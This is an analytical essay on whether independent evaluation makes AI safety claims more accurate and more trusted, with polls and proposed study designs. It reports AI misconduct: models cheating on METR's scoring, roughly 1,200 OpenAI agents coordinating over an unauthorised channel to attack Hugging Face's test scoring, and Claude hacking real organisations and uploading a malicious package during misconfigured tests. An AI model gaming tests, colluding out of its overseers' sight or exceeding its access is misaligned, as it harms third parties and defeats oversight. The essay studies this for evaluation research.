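The GPT-5 findings also improved accuracy indirectly, because once OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, any claim it made about the strength of its safeguards was more likely to be true.

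The earlier worked example illustrates how much this might matter. It had 800 true safety claims and 200 false ones, and a pass from the developer justified about 85% confidence. Suppose outsiders find the flaws behind half of the false claims and developers fix all of those flaws before reporting, leaving 900 true claims and 100 false ones. With the same error rates as before, the developers pass 882 of the true claims and 70 of the false ones, so a pass justifies about 93% confidence. A pass from the outside evaluator justified the same confidence in the earlier example, but here the outsiders have published nothing.

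This works only if the fixes last. A patch may block the attack the evaluator reported but not a close variant, so the evaluator should be able to test the patch before the developer makes its claim.

### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

An outside evaluator can make a result less precise but more accurate, as METR did in its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated.

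The range is so wide because the time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, and that length can change a lot depending on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model honestly completes 40% of the tasks that would take a skilled person 30 hours, and appears to complete another 20% by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Counting the cheating as failure gives a success rate of 40% and a time horizon below 30 hours, while counting it as success gives a rate of 60% and a horizon above 30 hours. If the success rate declines only slowly as tasks get longer, the second horizon could be many times the first.

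Neither way of scoring is simply correct. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the work, which is a reason to count the run as a failure. But it may have been able to do the task honestly and cheated because that was easier. Someone worried about what the model could do if it tried would not want to rely on the 11-hour figure.

A company could support almost any claim about its model by publishing only one of these numbers. METR published the range, which showed readers that the test could not settle the question. That is valuable, though it does not give them a better estimate of the model's abilities. METR did not regard the figures as robust, and it had already warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

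The problem is likely to get worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Outside evaluators and developers both need longer and harder tasks, and being independent doesn't help an evaluator produce them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An investigation after an incident has one great advantage over a test, because there may be records of what happened. Early accounts, such as thezvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, described the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a fairly simple theft of the answers to a hacking test.

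METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be understanding how the test was scored, not stealing the answers.

These details change what OpenAI would need to fix. Storing answers more securely might prevent a theft, but would do little to stop hundreds of agents from coordinating through an unmonitored channel. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, and Redwood Research also published one, so METR does not deserve sole credit for everything that became public. The evidence on the number of agents and messages is fairly strong because investigators can count them. The agents' motive is less certain, since METR had to infer it from what they wrote and did.

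The investigators had only six days on site and far too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents to go through the records. This was probably unavoidable, but it means the findings depend partly on how well those agents searched.

Anthropic's experience is a warning that a search for incidents can miss some. After the Hugging Face attack, it looked for similar incidents of its own, using AI agents to identify the tests in which Claude might have had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth.

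Human checks on a sample can limit this kind of error but not remove it. Suppose investigators read 300 messages, chosen at random from those the AI agents had dismissed as irrelevant, and find nothing important. They can then be about 95% confident that the agents wrongly dismissed fewer than 1% of the messages, which for 70,000 messages means fewer than 700. A sample of this size can therefore show that the agents' general description is sound, but it can easily miss the one message that explains how the attack began.

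### Outside tests that misled readers

An outsider's name can also make a result look more reliable than it is. For example, when Epoch AI published the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, it did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for it and could see most of the problems and solutions. This became public in December, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark.

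Epoch AI later said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and Epoch AI kept back a separate set that OpenAI could not see. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3, which scored only about 10%. The lower score doesn't prove cheating, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI may have given the earlier model more computing power or used a different selection of problems. The rerun did show that customers should not expect the advertised score from the released model.

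The same month, Meta misled readers with a leaderboard that it did not control. LMArena ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer. Meta advertised a place near the top for Llama 4 Maverick, but the ranked model was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked far lower when LMArena added it. Checking LMArena's arithmetic would not have revealed the problem, because the votes were genuine but were for a different version of the model. LMArena had not made sure that this was clear. It then corrected the record and tightened its rules.

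Both cases are strong evidence that outside involvement does not guarantee an accurate impression. In both, the weak point was an arrangement between the developer and the outsider that readers could not see. Outsiders also corrected the error in both cases, but only after news outlets had reported the flattering result.

### Tests that reached real companies

The failures of 2026 were more serious. One outside partner built the hacking tests behind all four incidents that Anthropic has described. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. As is normal for such tests, the models were running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released products, which makes a secure environment more important.

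According to thezvi, the model stopped in one of the first three incidents after identifying its target as real. It continued in the other two, and in one of them it uploaded a malicious software package that was downloaded 15 times.

The mistake harmed other people and undermined the tests. A tester who wrongly believes the environment is sealed will misinterpret what the model does in it, and may mistake a real attack for skilful play in a simulation. Neither Anthropic nor its partner noticed for months. The fourth incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August.

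Anthropic found that incident while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and might not have found it without METR's request. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them in a second stage, and found no other case as serious. A count of the problems METR itself discovered would include neither the incident nor the search that followed. Companies may check their own work more carefully when they expect someone else to look at it, and this could be one of the larger benefits of outside evaluation.

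Anthropic notes that the UK government's AI Security Institute also reported an incident of unsanctioned behaviour in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Outside testing means that a powerful model runs with its safeguards off in another place, where another organisation has to contain it. Evaluators should have to show that they can contain a model before they receive it.

### Why the cases do not give an average

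These cases show that outside evaluation can make results more accurate, but they weren't chosen at random, so they can't show its average effect on accuracy.

Developers mostly decide who examines them. Suppose half of all developers are careful and half are careless, and an outsider would find a serious error in 10% of the careful developers' reports and 40% of the careless ones'. If only the careful developers invite outsiders, the published reviews will show a serious error rate of 10%, while the average across all developers would be 25%. The reviews of risk reports described above all concern Anthropic, which chose to take part, so they are a poor guide to what METR would find at a company that refuses.

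Unpublished work distorts the record further. If outside evaluators find a serious problem in 30 of 100 engagements, the true rate is 30%. But if companies block half of those 30 reports and none of the others, the public will see 85 reports, 15 of which describe a serious problem, and the rate will appear to be 18%. Nobody outside the industry knows how many reports companies have blocked, or how many evaluators gave up before writing one.

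There is also a bias in the opposite direction. Evaluators have a reason to publicise an embarrassing mistake they discover, and journalists have a reason to cover it. Work that confirms the developer's figures gets much less attention. The well-known cases could therefore make outside evaluators look more useful than they usually are. The two biases may partly cancel out, but there is no way to tell from the cases themselves.

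Even a complete list of findings would not show what would have happened without the outside evaluator. Developers run more tests and correct more mistakes as a launch approaches, so they might have fixed some of the errors that outsiders reported without being told. The answer about training pressure in 2025 is unusual because METR's record shows that the company first gave the wrong answer, then corrected it after a further question.

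### A study that could measure the effect

The Gujarat trial could measure an average effect because researchers chose the plants by lot and then checked the auditors' readings. A study of AI evaluation could follow the same plan, with planted flaws in place of chimney readings. Nothing like it exists, but it would require no new science. It might work like this:

1. A group that takes no part in the testing prepares a set of models. Some have a known flaw, such as a hidden ability to write malicious code, and the rest do not.
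2. A lottery decides whether a developer's own staff or an outside team tests each model, and whether that team gets ordinary access or can also look inside the model.
3. Each team records its method in advance and sends its findings to a registrar before anyone else sees them.
4. The developer and the evaluator then go through their usual process of review and redaction, and produce a public report.
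5. Researchers compare the truth with both the original findings and the public report.

The lottery over access matters because outside teams usually have more independence but less access than inside teams. If a study compared the two and found no difference, independence might not help, or poor access might cancel out a large benefit from it. Testing all four combinations of independence and access would separate these explanations.

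| | Ordinary access | Access to the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer's staff** | What do insiders miss with basic tools? | How good is the best internal test? |
| **Outside team** | How good is a typical outside test today? | Does independence help when access is equal? |

Comparing the registered findings with the public reports would separate bad tests from bad reporting, which need different remedies.

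In the earlier worked example, the developer passed 70% of false claims and the outside evaluator passed 30%. The study would need only about 24 flawed models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Detecting a smaller difference, such as the drop from 70% to 50% that came from honest reporting alone in the example, would take about 93 in each group.

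For the larger effect, that means 48 tests of flawed models. Adding 48 tests of sound models would keep testers from assuming that every model was flawed, and would show how often they raise false alarms. At one or two weeks per test, ten teams could finish all 96 in roughly 10 to 19 weeks. The planted flaws would have to vary, because if all 48 were the same, the tests would only measure who had learned to spot that flaw.

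Developers would have to cooperate, but one that believes its internal testing is as good as anyone else's would benefit from proving it. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than accidental ones, as with the proficiency tests described earlier.

Researchers should therefore study real safety claims as well. Developers could register every claim before a launch, and a lottery could pick some for an outside check. Researchers would then follow all the models for a year and count the claims that turned out to be wrong. This method would miss flaws that nobody discovers. It would also need a much larger sample, because most claims are probably true. If one claim in five is false, each group would need about 120 claims to include 24 false ones.

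Illinois could provide some of this information when its compulsory audits begin in 2028, though developers may still choose their auditor. If the state also collected each auditor's findings before the company could comment, researchers could see how many problems auditors found and how many of those were made public.

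## Whether outside evaluation makes results more trusted

An accurate evaluation does little good unless readers believe it, and believing a poor one can do harm. Polls show that Americans want independent checks on AI systems, but they don't show whether an outside evaluator's report changes what people believe about a particular model, or whether people believe good reports more readily than bad ones.

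### What the polls measured

Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* reports that 67% of Americans have a positive impression of IVOs and 17% a negative one. The figures probably come from the national survey in Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), which had 2,036 interviews in late August and early September 2025 and a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points. Fathom is a nonprofit that takes no corporate donations, but it has a stake in the result because it sponsored California's IVO bill. Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025) also notes that Fathom works on governance models for state legislatures.

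Few people outside state politics had heard of IVOs in 2025, so most respondents were presumably reacting to a description. Fathom describes IVOs as independent and "expert-led", qualities few people would object to. People might be less enthusiastic if they knew that a company could choose and pay its own verifier.

Fathom's 2025 survey also found that 56% of Americans trust independent experts to govern AI, compared with 50% for technology companies and 35% for the federal government. The gap between the experts and the companies they would be checking is surprisingly small. The low figure for the government suggests that many Americans might discount results from a federal testing institute, though they may trust government scientists more than politicians.

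In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported stronger support for a related idea, with 86% of Americans saying they would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" and 9% saying they would not. The university ran the poll with its schools of business and of computing and engineering. *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*, by the Korean reporter 최, gives the sample as 1,202 adults, interviewed from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points.

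Quinnipiac's question is more informative than one about general impressions because it mentions a downside. But it is about standards rather than evaluators, and a company could test itself against a standard someone else wrote. The poll also followed a run of alarming news about AI agents, so some of the support may fade.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of 1,690 adults polled in July 2026 supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment. The same share wanted companies to be required to publish their safety test results.

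All of these questions measure approval of a policy. Someone can want the state to inspect restaurants and still doubt a particular restaurant's certificate. Fathom concedes in *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails*, which announces a later survey, that standard polls tend to produce "easy agreement on abstract principles". Its own 67% figure looks like an example of such agreement.

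Support for outside checks may reflect distrust that a good report would not remove. Gallup found that 30% of Americans who favour keeping rules on AI safety and data security trust AI at least somewhat, compared with 56% of those who want to develop it as quickly as possible. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The people who most want an evaluator may therefore be the hardest to reassure, especially if they learn that the company invited the evaluator.

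### What people look for in a verifier

In a 2026 survey, Alaina Smith, Jasmine McKenzie and Maurice Jones asked what makes verification credible. They prepared it for a technology commission of the Virginia General Assembly. The Assembly had told the commission to study IVOs and, if it recommended them, to examine whether a state agency could run a licensing scheme.

Kalkar and colleagues report that participants rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification. Participants thought IVOs were useful mainly for high-risk uses, where harm would be "severe or hard to reverse", or where existing oversight was inadequate. For catching real harms, they rated IVOs combined with other mechanisms "at least as favorably" as IVOs alone.

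The subject is specialised, so the participants were probably not a cross-section of the public, and their answers are a poor guide to what would persuade ordinary people. The survey and Kalkar and colleagues' account of it are also closely connected. Virginia State University's *Center for Responsible AI Staff* lists both Jones and Gabriella Waters, one of Kalkar's co-authors.

The high rating for expertise is reasonable, but it could mislead readers. An evaluator can advertise its expertise with a well-known name and an impressive staff page, but readers have much more trouble finding out what it saw and whether it could publish freely. Even an expert can do an evaluation confined to what the developer chooses to show, which Smith, McKenzie and Jones's report calls "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them".

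### Measuring trust with an experiment

Researchers could measure trust directly by showing people the same safety claim and randomly varying what they learn about who checked it. One group would see only the developer's report. A second would read that a named evaluator had examined the model's internals and could publish whatever it found. A third would read that the same evaluator had used only the public interface and that the developer had approved the evaluator's report.

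In the earlier worked example, a pass from a good outside evaluator justified 93% confidence, while a pass from one that missed as many false claims as the developer justified only 84%. If the second and third groups were both 93% confident, the evaluator's name would be raising trust in the weaker test about nine points above the justified level. Assuming individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 120 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point difference at the usual 5% threshold. The whole experiment would need fewer people than any of the polls above.

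The study would be worth repeating with legislators' staff, journalists and corporate buyers, because they act on evaluations that most of the public will never read. A repeat should also test a claim about an advanced model rather than a safety seal on a simple chatbot, because buyers can try the chatbot themselves but can't check whether a frontier model would help someone make a pathogen.

### Trust that the evaluation has not earned

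METR's tests of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023 show how an evaluator's name can reassure people too much even when no one lies. METR, then called ARC Evals, could not train GPT-4 further and never saw the final version, which could handle longer inputs and solved some problems better. OpenAI disclosed this in the system card and said METR would need to test the final version, and do its own further training, before anyone could reliably judge whether the model had certain dangerous abilities.

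Some people still took METR for an auditor. METR eventually stated that nobody should think it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and that its work had not provided meaningful oversight. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was also no formal expectation that its findings would affect the decision to release.

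Even people who worked on AI safety overestimated how much testing was happening. Many believed that METR routinely examined new models before launch, but the public record suggested that it had received no special access since the first half of 2023. A legislator with less time to follow the subject could easily make the same mistake.

Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, lists "false confidence or safety washing" among the possible limitations of audits in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, speaking in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, blames part of the problem on vague language. If nobody agrees on what an audit is, a company can call almost any exercise an audit.

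### Who has to prove that a model is safe?

In 2026 an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, argued that outside evaluation does more harm than good. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction but disagree widely about how likely this is, so the adviser thinks companies should have to prove that their research is safe before they continue. The adviser argued that evaluation instead puts the burden of proof on charities and government institutes, because companies carry on unless somebody else shows that a particular model is dangerous.

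The adviser also thinks evaluators' findings matter only if a law stops companies from releasing dangerous models. The adviser knew of no case in which an outside evaluation had forced a company to block, delay or restrict a model. Evaluation attracts money and talented people that could otherwise go to campaigning for such a law. Evaluators depend on companies for access, so they avoid criticising them, and the public takes their silence about the risk of extinction as a sign that the situation isn't urgent.

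A sympathetic reader added that even a true result can mislead. Someone who knows little about AI may hear that today's model can't cause a catastrophe and stop worrying about next year's. The reader suggested that it might be more helpful to share mainly information that makes people take the danger seriously, but admitted that such reasoning was a shaky basis for decisions. This would be a very bad policy for an evaluator, because once people knew that it published only alarming results, they would have no reason to take its next alarm seriously.

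Other people in the field disputed most of the argument. One replied that AI laws do exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that evaluators had helped to get them passed and taken seriously. Others thought testing had to come before regulation, because legislators can require tests more easily when competent testers are already doing them. American drug regulation developed in a similar way. Congress began requiring companies to prove that drugs are both safe and effective in 1962, after a public outcry over a disaster, but earlier laws had already given officials some of the powers and experience they needed.

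The reply was that the public already carries the burden of proof. In common-law countries, a new technology is generally legal until somebody persuades legislators to restrict it. This seems right, and it weakens the adviser's case considerably. If every outside evaluator closed, companies could still release their models, and everyone else would know less about them.

It is harder to judge whether evaluation draws effort away from regulation. Illinois has made outside audits compulsory and two federal proposals would do the same, so some legislators evidently think regulation can build on evaluators' work. The polls don't suggest that the public is complacent either. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until somebody can evaluate their safety. But most respondents have probably never heard of METR or Apollo, so the polls can't rule out that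 evaluations falsely reassure the officials and customers who know of these groups.

The adviser's criticism applies best to reports that find no evidence of danger after a limited search. If readers treat such a report as proof of safety, the company gets the benefit of the doubt and gains credibility from the evaluator's reputation.

### Bringing trust into line with the evidence

Evaluators could prevent some of this by stating clearly what they did not test. *Audit Cards* finds that most evaluation reports omit the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the access they had, and proposes a standard format for reporting them. Without a standard, candour can put an evaluator at a disadvantage, because a report that lists ten limitations may look weaker than one that lists none, even if the second evaluator just left them out. A common format would at least let readers see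 what a report had omitted.

The limits of an evaluation also need to appear wherever the evaluator's name does. OpenAI disclosed the gaps in METR's access to GPT-4, but people who heard only that METR had tested the model did not learn about them. A company could make its announcement less impressive but much harder to misunderstand by saying that the evaluator spent three weeks testing an earlier version for two named risks and did not see the final version.

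Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to separate the tests they planned in advance from those they thought of along the way. This would help readers because an evaluator that tries enough tests may get a striking result by chance. They also want companies to be able to respond to the findings, and any unresolved dispute to stay in the assessment record.

Their most useful proposal is to treat a well-supported finding of "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, so that a company can't improve its result by withholding information. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose companies withhold essential records for 100 of the 200 false claims in the earlier example and for 80 of the 800 true ones. Among the claims it can examine properly, the evaluator passes 95% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. If it also passes every claim it can't examine, because it found nothing wrong, it passes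 764 true claims and 130 false ones, so about 85% of the claims it passes are true.

If the evaluator marks those 180 claims "insufficient evidence" instead, it passes 684 true claims and 30 false ones, and a pass warrants about 96% confidence. Only 80 of the 180 unexamined claims are true, so readers who started at 80% should lower their confidence in them to about 44%. Withholding records would then hurt a company's credibility and shift more of the burden of proof onto it, even without a new law. This works only if readers notice the finding and evaluators can afford to disappoint a client who expected a pass.

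Evaluators also need to publish unfavourable results, because readers have reason to trust them less if every result is favourable. In the earlier example, where 80% of claims are true, an evaluator that passes 30% of false claims will pass about 82% of all claims, so it would pass 20 in a row only about 2% of the time. An evaluator that passes 70% of false claims would do so about 12% of the time. Readers who see only favourable reports, 20 in a row, should therefore suspect that the evaluator is lenient or that companies have blocked or redacted the unfavourable ones.

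An evaluator's final reports may also all be favourable because it finds flaws early and the developer fixes them. Readers can tell this apart from leniency only if each report also describes what was wrong with the model before the fixes.
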